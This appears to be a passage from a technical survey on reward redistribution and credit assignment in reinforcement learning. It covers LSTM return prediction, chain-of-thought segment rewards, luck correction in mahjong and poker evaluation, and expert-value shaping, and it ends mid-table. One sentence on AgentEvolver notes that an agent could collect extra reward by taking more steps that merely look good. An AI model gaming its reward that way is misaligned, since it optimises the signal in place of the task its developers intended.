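Arjona-Medina and colleagues give another reason to use a recurrent network. A feed-forward network predicts the return separately at each step, so its errors change from step to step and create spurious rewards. An LSTM carries its memory forward, so consecutive errors tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next. If each prediction has an error with a standard deviation of 5, the difference between two uncorrelated errors has a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, this falls to about 2.2. The same argument may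 apply to mahjong, where it would favour a GRU over a network that sees only the latest round.

### Does a change in the prediction reveal a cause?

Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, and say that one of the main difficulties is telling lucky results from earned ones. A prediction of the outcome can't do this by itself. For example, a step that only reveals information can change the prediction without influencing the outcome.

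Suppose a player guesses whether a face-down card is red or black, then turns it over, and wins 1 if the guess was right and 0 otherwise. The predicted result is 0.5 before and after the guess, so the guess earns no reward. Turning the card over moves the prediction to 1 or 0 and earns +0.5 or −0.5, although it cannot change the result. In a single game, this credits the wrong step. Over many games, the reward for turning the card over averages zero, so the misplaced credit adds noise but no bias, and the player does not learn to value that step.

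If players may look at the card before guessing, those who look and use the information always win. The prediction therefore rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as a player decides to look, and looking earns +0.5. This credit is deserved, because without looking the player would win only half the time. But a predictor trained on players who ignore what they see would give looking no credit.

A more serious error occurs if the predictor has less information than the player. In a card game, for example, strong players might raise the stakes only with a good hand. They win 80% of games with good hands and 20% with bad ones, the two kinds are equally common, and raising does not affect who wins. A predictor without access to the cards learns that 80% of raises are followed by a win, so a raise moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.8 and receives a reward of 0.3. A learner that raises with a bad hand gets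 the same reward, but its chance of winning is still 20%. Training on the sum of rewards to the end of the game corrects the mistake, because the rewards after the raise total −0.6 on average, but a learner trained only on the immediate reward learns to raise with every hand.

A predictor that is given the hand starts at 0.8 or 0.2, and the raise doesn't change its prediction. In general, if the predictor's input includes everything the player based the choice on, only chance determines which of two possible actions the player takes in a given situation. Any difference between the two actions' average results is then caused by the action. RUDDER's theory satisfies this condition because its action values use the full state. A predictor trained on game records often doesn't, because players may have acted on information missing from the records.

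### Least squares, attention and counterfactuals

Least-squares methods fit step rewards to the observed returns instead of predicting the return from the beginning of a sequence. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* proves that a learner can explore efficiently on this basis. Its total shortfall compared with the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, train a neural network $\hat r$ in this way, with the loss

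$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

This loss assumes that the return is approximately a sum of separate contributions. That suits the distance a robot runs, but not a placement in mahjong. There are also far fewer returns than steps, so many sets of rewards can fit the data equally well. In the key example, a reward of 1 for picking up the key fits every episode, but so does a reward of 1 for reaching the door with it, so the method does not favor the earlier step.

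Adding up the rewards of a long episode for every training step is expensive, so Ren and colleagues use a random sample of $K$ steps and multiply the sum by $T/K$. They prove that this adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$T^2\cdot\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big),$$

where the variance is taken over the steps of an episode. With ten steps, the factor in front of the variance is 100 for $K=1$, about 11 for $K=5$ and zero for $K=10$. A small sample thus favours rewards that are nearly equal throughout an episode. At $K=1$, and if all episodes have the same length, each action simply receives the average return of the episodes that contain it, divided by $T$. Ren and colleagues found the penalty crucial to their results, probably because it rules out extreme solutions that happen to fit the totals.

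Attention offers another way to connect distant steps. In Temporal Value Transport, a network with a memory looks up earlier moments that are relevant to its current prediction, and those moments receive extra reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that this extra reward may change which policy is best. Attention also shows which moments the network used for its prediction, and these may not be the moments that caused the result.

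Counterfactual methods ask how likely the result would have been with a different action. Hindsight Credit Assignment, one of several such methods that Selvakumar summarises, does this by learning which actions tend to precede a given outcome. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{outcome}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{outcome}\mid s)}=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{outcome})}{\pi(a\mid s)} .$$

If the agent picks up the key in half of all episodes but in every successful one, the ratio is 2, so the action doubles the chance of success. If it waves in half of all episodes and half of the successful ones, the ratio is 1 and waving gets no credit. Like the action value, the ratio measures a causal effect only if $s$ contains everything that influenced the choice. A later method, COCOA, reduces spurious credit by measuring how actions contribute to a rewarding event instead of to a particular state.

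In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to identify the earlier events that best explain a finished episode's result and give each a weight. A program then moves the reward to those events without changing the total. In one version of the prompt, the criterion is whether the result would have been less expected without the event. They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools, and postponed the rewards for technology achievements until the end of the episode. PPO alone stayed close to random play. With episodes limited to 1,000 steps, the method scored about twice as much as LaRe, an earlier method that also uses a language model. With a limit of 150 steps, their scores were close. The method doesn't test the model's explanations by changing an event and replaying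 the game, so it depends on the model's existing knowledge of such games.

### Segments of reasoning

Training language models to reason involves the same kind of delayed reward, and a segment of the reasoning can take the place of a round. The model writes a long chain of thought, and a program then checks only the final answer. In the most common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model responds to each question several times, and each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the other rewards in the group. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage.

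Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER's optimality condition to this setting without training a separate predictor. They first split the chain of thought at line breaks and similar markers. They then repeatedly merge the neighbouring segments in which the model was least uncertain about its next words, until the desired number of segments remains. After each segment, they measure the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it stopped there and the probability that it would write out a known reference solution. The change in the sum of the two determines the segment's share of the reward. They include the second probability to credit useful ideas that still need several lines of work before they lead to the answer.

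Ielanskyi and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters for 500 steps. The table shows the proportion of correct answers on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Problems | Before training | GRPO | RREDCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0.908 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.429 | 0.600 | 0.583 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.267 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Minerva | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.935 |
| MATH500 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.823 |

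RREDCoT did better on four of the five sets, but its advantage is small compared with the gain from training at all. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, and the model answered each one eight times, so the largest difference is 14 correct answers out of 240. RREDCoT also needed 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as training without redistribution, and the comparison does not show what GRPO would achieve with the same amount. The two runs may also have scored final answers differently.

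The main experiment departs from the theory in two ways. To keep the total reward the same, the shares must add up to 1, but Ielanskyi and colleagues divide each change by the sum of the absolute changes. If three segments change the probabilities by +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3, the shares add up to only 0.6, so an answer with more wrong turns has a smaller total weight. The training formula also multiplies each segment by its own share and leaves out the shares of later segments. It therefore treats each segment as the whole task, which is safe only if the redistribution is close to optimal.

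In a second experiment, on a smaller model, the shares were all positive and did add up to 1. But positive shares make every segment of a correct answer more likely, including mistakes that the model later corrected. The resulting model scored higher than a GRPO-trained model on three of five problem sets and lower on the other two.

The alternative is to estimate each segment's value by having the model finish its reasoning many times from that point. This took 100 hours of graphics-processor time for 30 problems with up to 40 segments each. RREDCoT's shares agreed fairly well with these estimates, especially toward the end of the reasoning. Methods that measure how much a segment influenced the text of the answer agreed mainly with each other. They don't use the correct answer, so they can't tell whether a segment led toward or away from it. RREDCoT uses the correct answer, but it also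 needs a reference solution, and its estimates can be badly wrong if a problem has several very different solutions.

### Turns in a conversation or task

When a language model carries out a task in several turns, such as ordering a product on a website, each turn can be treated as a round. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a method very close to RUDDER, called SPA-RL. After each turn, a small network estimates progress as a number between 0 and 1, and the increase in this estimate is the turn's reward. *T2SPO* (2026) instead uses a ready-made network, which needs no further training and estimates progress by comparing the current attempt with earlier successful ones. It adds the result to the reward for the whole task. In a simulated household and a simulated online shop, its overall success rate was higher than that reported for GRPO. Successful attempts contain few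 dead ends, so the estimates may be less reliable after a serious mistake.

In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a language model labels each step good or bad, and the step receives +1 or −1 in addition to the outcome reward. These step rewards are not differences between predictions, so they need not cancel over an episode. An agent might therefore collect more reward by taking more steps that look good.

Selvakumar also tried a language-model version of the bookmarking method, which gives more weight to turns that change something in the apps the agent is using. Its success rate was 45.8%, compared with 35.4% for the same training with equal weights. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the difference is 5 of 48 logged attempts.

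*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a turn that reveals information deserves credit. In one of its 180 scenarios, Leo offers to help Maya with a presentation, and only Maya knows whether she can attend. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't. Each scenario has two such versions, or worlds, which differ in one private fact and share no correct plan.

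During training, the model plays the same role in both worlds. After each of its turns, the program prompts the model for the plan it would record if the conversation ended there, then checks that plan in both worlds. A plan that fits its own world raises the potential by 0.25. Once the private fact is known in both conversations, the potential rises by another 0.10 if the plan from the other world would not fit. The reward for each turn is the change in potential. The potential returns to zero at the end, so the total equals the final reward, which is 0.8 for a plan that works and 0.2 for a conversation that supports it.

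Suppose Leo at first plans to present in both worlds, then learns the truth and chooses the right plan in each:

| Reward for Leo's turns | Maya can attend | Maya can't attend |
|---|---|---|
| First turn, plans to present | 0 | 0.25 |
| Turn after which the plan is right in both worlds | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Last turn, complete success | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

In the second world, Leo earns 0.25 for a plan that was right by luck. The comparison between worlds adds 0.10 only when the plan depends on the private fact, so it rewards using information rather than guessing luckily. It does not show that Leo's turn brought the fact out, because the reward is the same whether Leo asked a good question or Maya mentioned the fact without being asked. Kang and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want to reward correct plans, not questions as such.

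They trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks. A task counted as a success if the plan worked and the conversation supported it.

| Training | Successful tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 20.4% |
| PPO, reward at the end | 60 | 25.0% |
| GRPO, reward at the end | 63 | 26.3% |
| Paired worlds | 68 | 28.3% |
| Paired worlds, credit moved to random turns | 63 | 26.3% |
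| Paired worlds, second plan from the same world | 63 | 26.3% |
| Paired worlds, comparison before the fact is known | 62 | 25.8% |

PPO is the fairest comparison because it trained on the same 96 scenarios, while GRPO covered only 48 to keep the number of conversations equal. The full method did best, and each change to how it assigns credit made it worse, as one would expect if both the timing and the second world matter. But each success rate has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, and the trained models differ by at most eight tasks. When two copies of the same model talked to each other, the full method's advantage over PPO shrank to 1.1 points.

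## Separating luck from good play in a round reward

A round reward includes luck even if the outcome predictor is exact. Suppose a player is dealt an almost complete hand, plays it no better than anyone else would, and wins 8,000 points. The prediction rises because the player has more points, so the round reward is positive. Suphx's predictor receives no information about tiles, so the reward would be the same for winning 8,000 points with a poor hand.

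Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that winning a difficult round should earn more than winning an easy one. They suggest measuring a round's difficulty by comparing the players' opening hands, which a training program can see in self-play, but they report no results.

If a program used such a measure to halve the reward for winning with a strong hand but left the penalty for losing unchanged, the learner would become too cautious with its best hands. Subtracting the value of the luck from the reward is safer.

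### The luck term

Let $h$ be everything that has happened before a chance event, including what the players cannot see, and let $c$ be the outcome of the event, such as a particular deal. A value function $V$ assigns a number to the situation after the event. The luck term is the value after the actual event minus the average value over all possible events:

$$L = V(h,c)-\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid h)\,V(h,c').$$

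Its expectation is zero, because averaging the first part over the possible events gives the second part:

$$\mathbb{E}[L\mid h]=\sum_{c}p(c\mid h)\,V(h,c)-\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid h)\,V(h,c')=0 .$$

Subtracting $L$ from a round reward $r$ therefore leaves the average reward unchanged. The proof requires the correct probabilities, which follow from the rules of the game, but it doesn't require $V$ to be accurate. The quality of $V$ affects only the variance:

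$$\operatorname{Var}(r-L)=\operatorname{Var}(r)+\operatorname{Var}(L)-2\operatorname{Cov}(r,L).$$

The variance falls only if the covariance is more than half the variance of $L$, so a poor value function can make the reward noisier.

Suppose a player starts a round with a predicted game reward of 20 and is equally likely to get a strong deal, worth 40 on average, or a weak one, worth 0. Playing the hand well adds 5 to the final prediction, and playing it badly subtracts 5. The table shows the round reward alone and after subtracting a luck term calculated with each of three value functions. One is exact, one underestimates the difference between the deals by half, and one confuses the two deals.

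| Deal and play | Round reward | Exact values (40, 0) | Weak values (30, 10) | Reversed values (0, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, played well | +25 | +5 | +15 | +45 |
| Strong, played badly | +15 | −5 | +5 | +35 |
| Weak, played well | −15 | +5 | −5 | −35 |
| Weak, played badly | −25 | −5 | −15 | −45 |
| Average when played well | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Variance if good and bad play are equally common | 425 | 25 | 125 | 1,625 |

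The unadjusted reward is 30 points higher for playing a strong hand badly than for playing a weak hand well. With exact values, the adjusted reward depends only on the play. Even the reversed values give the right average reward for good play, but a learner would need far more games to learn that average.

The same holds for a policy gradient. Luck after a discard averages zero whichever tile the player chose, and luck before it acts as a baseline, so subtracting either leaves the average gradient unchanged. The correction also preserves the player's credit for preparing well. A flexible hand that many tiles would improve has a higher average value over the possible draws, and the luck term removes only the difference between the hand's value after the actual draw and that average.

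### Learning the value function from games

The luck term comes from research on measuring how well poker players play. White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, divide a player's result into a constant for the player's position, the changes in value caused by chance, and the changes caused by the players' actions. They call the last part skill, but it includes every player's actions. In mahjong, it would include an opponent's careless discard that completes the player's hand, since a discard is not a chance event.

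Earlier researchers designed value functions by hand. White and Bowling instead chose the function that gives the adjusted results the smallest variance on recorded games. For a function linear in its inputs, this is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. They trained on 450,000 poker hands and tested on another 50,000. In two-player poker with fixed bet sizes between a program and humans, their method, MIVAT, reduced the standard deviation of the result from 5.67 to 2.39, so the same precision would take less than a fifth as many hands. A value function designed by experts reduced the standard deviation to 2.24, so the learned one came close without expert knowledge.

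### MJ-DLVAT: luck in mahjong placements

A mahjong game involves hundreds of chance events, compared with only a few in a poker hand. Ogami extended MIVAT to mahjong with MJ-DLVAT, a method that estimates a player's average placement from fewer games. It first divides each game into rounds using the feed-forward predictor described earlier, with its predictions fixed at both ends. It then adjusts the change in each round by subtracting luck terms for three kinds of event.

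When a player draws a tile, a convolutional network estimates the value of the position for each of the 34 kinds of tile. The program averages these values, weighted by the number of tiles of each kind left in the wall, and compares the average with the value for the tile actually drawn. The network outputs a value for each of the four players and adjusts them to add up to zero, because a player can only place higher if another places lower.

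A separate network estimates the value of the hands in the opening deal. There are about $10^{11}$ possible deals, far too many to average exactly, so the program compares the actual deal with randomly sampled ones, using one sample during training and five during evaluation. The expected difference in value is still zero because the actual and sampled deals come from the same distribution.

The third kind of event is the hidden bonus. A player who wins after declaring riichi turns over hidden indicator tiles, which may raise the score of the hand. Suppose the predicted game reward is 20 without a bonus and 35 with one, and the chance of a bonus is 30%. The average is 24.5, so the luck term is +10.5 for a player who gets the bonus and −4.5 for one who misses it. This calculation needs only the outcome predictor, not another value network.

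Adding the adjusted rounds to the starting prediction of 2.5 gives the estimated placement for the game. Because the predictions between the two fixed ends cancel,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[2.5+\sum_{k}\big(\Phi_k-\Phi_{k-1}-L_k\big)\Big]
=\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{placement}-\sum_k L_k\Big]=\mathbb{E}[\text{placement}] .$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the predictor outputs. To keep it unbiased for the bonus in the last round, the program must also use exact placements for the results that did not happen, which it can calculate from the totals.

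The predictor accounts for only about 38% of the variance in placement. Its errors can't bias the estimate, but they add noise to the round results that the value networks train on.

Of Ogami's 910,000 Tenhou games, those with players who had played more than 6,000 formed the test set, and the value networks trained on the rest. On the test set, the luck terms reduced the variance of placement as follows:

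| Luck terms subtracted | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|
| Drawn tiles | 39.9% |
| Dealt tiles | 3.1% |
| Hidden bonus tiles | 2.0% |
| All three | 45.5% |

The separate reductions nearly add up to the total, as expected if the luck terms are uncorrelated. With 45.5% less variance, a test like Suphx's 5,760 games on Tenhou would need about 3,140 games for the same precision and would take a little over two months instead of four.

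The small effect of the deal is surprising, because a player receives 13 tiles in the deal and draws only 10 to 20 more in a round. Sampling is part of the reason. With a single comparison deal, the adjusted result has the lowest variance when the network outputs differences between hands that are half their true size. If the network learned this, using it with five samples would remove about 70% of the variance it could remove with exact averages. Exact averages would then raise the 3.1% only to about 4.4%, so the small effect must be mostly due to something else. Perhaps the value of an opening hand depends mostly on which tiles arrive later.

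To check for bias, Ogami compared each test player's estimated and actual average placements. Each player's average correction was between −0.03 and 0.03. If the luck terms account for 45% of the placement variance of 1.25, their average over 6,000 games has a standard error of about 0.01, so a few corrections of 0.02 or 0.03 among dozens of players are roughly what chance would produce.

Ogami also tried judging the discards directly, using an error rate that measures how much value a player loses per discard according to a strong mahjong program. The error rate fell steadily from 0.896 in Tenhou's beginner room to 0.410 in the top room, but within the top room it had little relation to players' placements. Luck has little effect on this measure, but the program's mistakes distort it, so a player who is better than the program may appear to be worse.

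### Using luck terms in training

MJ-DLVAT evaluates players, but a training program could in principle use the same luck terms, since self-play reveals every tile. The gain would probably be modest compared with that from round rewards. In the simple model of ten independent rounds, observing each round's contribution cuts the number of games needed tenfold, and removing 45.5% of the remaining variance would then cut that number by slightly less than half. Evaluating a value network at every draw would also slow down each game.

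A critic may already remove part of the luck. If its input includes the player's own hand, it predicts a higher reward for a strong hand, and that prediction is subtracted from the reward. Li and colleagues don't say whether Suphx had such a critic. The one they propose for future versions would remove more luck because its input would include every tile.

A critic can use tiles hidden from the player without biasing the gradient. The policy chooses its discard from visible information only, so the critic's estimate still works as a baseline. If the critic is also given the order of the wall, it can predict many later draws and remove some of their luck in advance. Reward variance reduction, a 2022 method for training mahjong programs, uses a relative value network that takes the hidden tiles as input. However, lower variance doesn't guarantee a stronger player, as the TanyaoDojo developers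 found when they gave their critic all four hands.

### Duplicate deals

Tournaments can reduce the effect of luck without a value function by having different players play the same tiles. In the contests that Lu and Li describe in *Mahjong AI Competition*, four programs play each set of tiles 24 times, once for every way of assigning the programs to the four seats. Each seat always receives the same tiles, so each program plays each seat's tiles six times. The contests use the official international rules, and their host, Botzone, still used this duplicate format in 2026.

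The format does not remove all luck. A different discard early in the round can change who claims a tile and which hands are worth pursuing, so the same tiles may suit one strategy by chance. Each set already had 24 games, but the finals still grew from 128 sets in the first contest to 512 sets (12,288 games) in the next two.

Kuaishou's *MahjongMaster*, which came third in the first contest's final, used duplicate deals in training as well. Its developers rewarded it with score differences under the duplicate format to reduce variance. They did not report a comparison with ordinary rewards.

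Whether this helps depends on how many comparison games there are. Suppose the shared tiles account for a fraction $d$ of the variance $\sigma^2$ of a score. If the program subtracts the average score from $n$ other games with the same tiles, and these games are otherwise independent, the variance becomes

$$(1-d)\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big)\sigma^2 .$$

One comparison game lowers the variance below $\sigma^2$ only if the tiles account for more than half of $\sigma^2$. If their share is $d=0.45$, one comparison game would raise the variance by 10%, while 23 would lower it by about 43%. The extra games also take time that could be used to play new deals. A learned value function avoids these extra games because it needs only one game with each set of tiles.

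The winner of the first contest used a simpler technique, clipping the scores to a smaller range. Clipping also reduces variance, but it changes the objective. With scores capped at 30, a program has no reason to turn a 30-point hand into a 60-point one. Luck terms and duplicate deals avoid this problem.

### AIVAT: luck in the players' own choices

Even a perfect correction for the tiles leaves the randomness in a player's own choice of actions. Strong players in games with hidden information vary their actions because opponents could exploit a predictable strategy. Suppose a poker program bluffs half the time with a certain hand, and the game reward averages 10 when it bluffs and 4 when it doesn't. In a game where it bluffs, the program appears to gain 3 over the average of 7, although it followed the same strategy either way.

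*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) treats a program's choices of action as chance events. If the evaluator knows the program's probabilities for each action, the correction is again the value after the chosen action minus the average over the possible actions. The proof that its expectation is zero is also the same.

AIVAT combines this with averaging over the hands the program might have held. An opponent who cannot see the program's cards would have acted the same way whatever they were, as long as the program's visible actions were the same. The evaluator can therefore use one real game to calculate the result for each possible hand, weighting each result by the probability that the program would have been dealt that hand and played it the same way.

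Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with a program playing against itself:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips |
|---|---|
| Actual winnings | 25.96 |
| MIVAT | 21.29 |
| MIVAT with averaging over possible hands | 16.07 |
| AIVAT | 8.10 |

The last figure means that about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. The value function came from a heavily simplified version of the game in which most card situations were indistinguishable, so a better value function might have achieved more. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game for which Burch and colleagues had nearly exact values, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation in self-play. It removed 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, for which the self-play values were less suitable.

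The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five human professionals at a time. It lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correcting for luck, AIVAT estimated a gain of 48 for the same hands, with a standard error of 25. Bad luck could easily explain the actual loss, which was smaller than its standard error, and the corrected result suggests that Pluribus was the stronger player.

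An evaluator rarely knows a human's action probabilities, and Ogami did not attempt this correction for Tenhou players. In self-play, however, the training program knows the action probabilities of all four players. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) address the corresponding problem in training. Generalized advantage estimation, the standard method in PPO, adds up temporal-difference errors over several steps, so it includes noise from the actions the policy happens to choose later. Their remedy is to use a critic that estimates the value of each action and to average over the policy's possible actions at every step.

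### Fixing the value function in advance

Any value function gives an unbiased estimate, but only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the games it will correct, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) show in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Luck averages zero over all possible games, but in a particular set of games its average is usually a little above or below zero. Someone who adjusts the values after seeing the results can push that average further from zero in either direction.

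Kim and Sandholm showed this on the Pluribus hands by giving every position its own adjustable value. When they minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. When they instead optimised the test statistic, they could show with overwhelming statistical significance that each player was winning, and also that each was losing.

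They then trained a more reasonable value function on different hands from the ones it corrected. It learned from only 1,000 hands at a time, and the standard error for Pluribus rose from 88 with the actual winnings to 99 with the corrected ones. Giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain lowered the standard error to 75, with an estimated bias of 3. They report that this weighting reduces the number of hands needed by 43% compared with their unweighted estimate, but the reduction is about 27% compared with using the actual winnings.

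Ogami's value networks meet the condition because they were trained on games that were not in the test. A self-play program could meet it by correcting each new batch of games with a value function learned from earlier batches, and only then updating the function.

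## Expert predictions and the learner's own future play

An outcome predictor trained on expert logs estimates a position's value, assuming experts play the remaining rounds. This assumed way of playing is the estimate's continuation policy. For Suphx's predictor, it is the play of top Tenhou players. In self-play, copies of the program play the remaining rounds instead, and their results from the same position may be better or worse than the experts'.

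### Why the experts' value is a reasonable target

Let $V^e_k$ be the exact average game reward after round $k$ if experts play all the remaining rounds, with $V^e_K=R$ at the end. Suppose the opponents' play is fixed, and the learner plays each round so as to maximise the average of $V^e$ after it. If the learner played the round as an expert would, this average would equal the value before the round. Its best way of playing does at least as well:

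$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^e_k\mid x^1,\dots,x^{k-1}\big]\ \ge\ V^e_{k-1}.$$

Every round reward is therefore zero or more on average. Adding them up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-V^e_0=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^e_k-V^e_{k-1}\big]\ \ge\ 0 ,$$

so the learner does at least as well as the experts over the whole game. This is a case of the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. It holds even for a learner that treats each round as the whole task. But the theorem guarantees only that the learner matches the experts, and the best possible policy may be much better.

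### A gamble that experts should refuse

Suppose a learner can play safe, which is worth 0, or gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to a position worth 50 or to a trailing position. Experts in the trailing position average −60. The learner is better at coming from behind and averages −20 there.

| | Experts finish the game | The learner finishes the game |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble succeeds | +50 | +50 |
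| Gamble fails | −60 | −20 |
| Average of the gamble | −5 | +15 |
| Safe play | 0 | 0 |

A learner trained on single rounds with the experts' values refuses the gamble and gives up 15 points each time. The theorem still holds, because the 0 from refusing is better than the −5 an expert would get from gambling. The problem arises as the learner gets better at playing from behind. The predictions for trailing positions become too low, so the learner avoids risks that are now worth taking.

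Adding up the rewards through the end of the game also corrects this error. After a failed gamble, the later round rewards average +40, which raises the gamble's total from −5 to +15.

The opposite error occurs when the learner is weaker than the experts. If experts averaged −20 when trailing and the learner averaged −60, the predictor would reward a gamble that loses the learner 5 points on average. Suphx began self-play after learning to imitate strong players, so its errors of this kind were probably moderate.

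Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, calculate how much a learner can lose by relying on imperfect values. Let $\varepsilon$ be the difference between the expert's estimated value and the value under optimal play. They construct a task in which a learner that looks only one step ahead falls short of the optimum by order $\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the learner maximises the sum of shaped rewards over $k$ steps, its loss is at most of order $\gamma^k\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^k)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ falls from 9 for one step to about 1.4 for five. The mahjong equivalent would be to add up the rewards of the next few rounds.

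### Errors, unfamiliar positions and changing opponents

The improvement argument requires an exact predictor. If every prediction before the last round can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, a worse way of playing a round can look better by up to $2\varepsilon$. The last round adds no error because the payout is known, so the guarantee weakens to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]\ \ge\ V^e_0-2\varepsilon(K-1).$$

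In a ten-round game with errors of up to 2 points, the learner could end up 36 points below the experts. This is a worst case, but the errors may not average out, because a learner that looks for high predictions tends to find the ones that are too high.

The errors are likely to be largest in positions that experts rarely reach. This should be a limited problem in mahjong. A position between rounds consists of little more than four point totals, the dealer and a few counters, so a million recorded games contain close matches for most combinations. A weak or reckless learner might still often reach standings that are rare among experts.

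Research on offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of records, shows how badly this can go in larger tasks. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained simulated walking robots on nine sets of recorded movements. The training balances scoring well on a learned value function against staying close to the recorded actions. They compared a single policy with a chain of four, each moving a quarter as far and staying close to the one before it.

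| Weight given to the value function | Single policy | Chain of four |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Medium | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| High | 19.3 | 41.4 |

Relying too heavily on the value function ruined the single policy and eventually the chain as well. The chain's advantage is hard to interpret, because its first policy also affects how the value function is trained. In a control experiment that tied all later policies to the first one, the average score was about the same. Choi and colleagues also tested value functions whose training does not depend on the policy, which is closer to Suphx's fixed predictor. With these, longer chains helped on some tasks but failed on two sets of expert records, where a single step still worked well.

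The argument also requires opponents to keep playing as they did in the logs. In self-play, the opponents change along with the learner. A narrow lead may be worth 40 against people but only 30 against copies of the learner that attack the leader more effectively.

Training only against copies has its own risk, which is that the program may play poorly with other kinds of players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players need one another's support. An earlier program, DORA, learned the game by self-play without human data. It did very well against copies of itself but poorly with six human-like players. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore penalised their program, Diplodocus, for departing from a policy that imitates people.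 In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among all players with more than two games. The risk is probably smaller in mahjong, which involves much less cooperation.

For a learner that will play against people, expert logs represent its opponents' play fairly well, but not its own. The ideal predictor would predict the results of games with the learner in one seat and experts in the other three. No log contains such games until the learner has played them, though a developer could approximate them by having the learner play against opponents trained by imitation.

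### When past success is a sign of skill

Winning a round improves a player's position and is also evidence that the player is skilled. The forecasts of a predictor trained on games between people of different strengths include both effects. In self-play, the players are equally skilled copies, so winning a round is not evidence of greater skill.

Suppose half the players in the logs are strong and half are weaker. In any position, strong players average 10 points more than equal copies would, and weaker players average 10 points less. Strong players win a large hand in the first round 30% of the time, weaker players 20%, and equal copies 25%. Among equal copies, the position after the first round is worth 30 points with such a win and −10 without one.

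Of the players who won the hand in the logs, 60% are strong, so their average reward is

$$0.6\cdot 40+0.4\cdot 20=32 .$$

Only 46.7% of the others are strong, and their average is about −10.7. The predictor therefore assigns the win 42.7 points, while in self-play it is worth 40, so the learner would take slightly too many risks to win large hands. The gap in skill here is probably larger than in a room that admits only strong players. The predictor's forecast can rise by at most 10, the strong players' full advantage, however many rounds it is given.

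Leaving out the earlier rounds, as wongsingfo suggested for Mortal's predictor, removes only part of this error. The example uses one round, and the player's total already includes that round's score. Omitting history also discards useful information if the opponents differ, as human players do.

American football analysts have the same problem with expected points, a forecast of how many points a team will score from its current position. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (Brill, Yee and colleagues, 2024) reports that good teams account for 32% of plays and bad teams for 26%, and that good teams score 0.7 more points per drive (one continuous spell with the ball). A model that ignores team quality therefore overestimates what an average team would score. Brill and colleagues add the betting market's predicted margin of victory as an input, then set it to zero to get the forecast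 for evenly matched teams.

A mahjong predictor could similarly take all four players' ratings as inputs during training and receive four equal ratings in self-play. The extra inputs require more data, and Brill and colleagues warn that flexible models easily overfit when they include many measures of quality. Ratings are also noisy, and there is no suitable rating for a program that becomes stronger than every recorded player.

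Ratings can distort comparisons between players, too. *nflWAR* (2018), a system for evaluating football players, leaves team strength out of its win forecast. Otherwise a bad team would start each game with a lower forecast, and its players would get too much credit. This problem doesn't arise in self-play if all four ratings are equal.

### When the experts know more than the learner

Experts may also act on information the learner doesn't observe. In mahjong, the players' tiles have little direct effect on this kind of prediction, because everyone gets new tiles before the next round. In other tasks, missing information can reverse the shaping reward.

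*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* gives the example of a robot learning to walk down a hallway. The right step size varies at random, and the robot cannot sense it, but the people or programs that produced the training records could. One demonstrator always used this information correctly when unstable, and another always did the opposite.

| Source of the values | Robot unstable | Robot stable | Shaping reward for becoming stable |
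|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal play by the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
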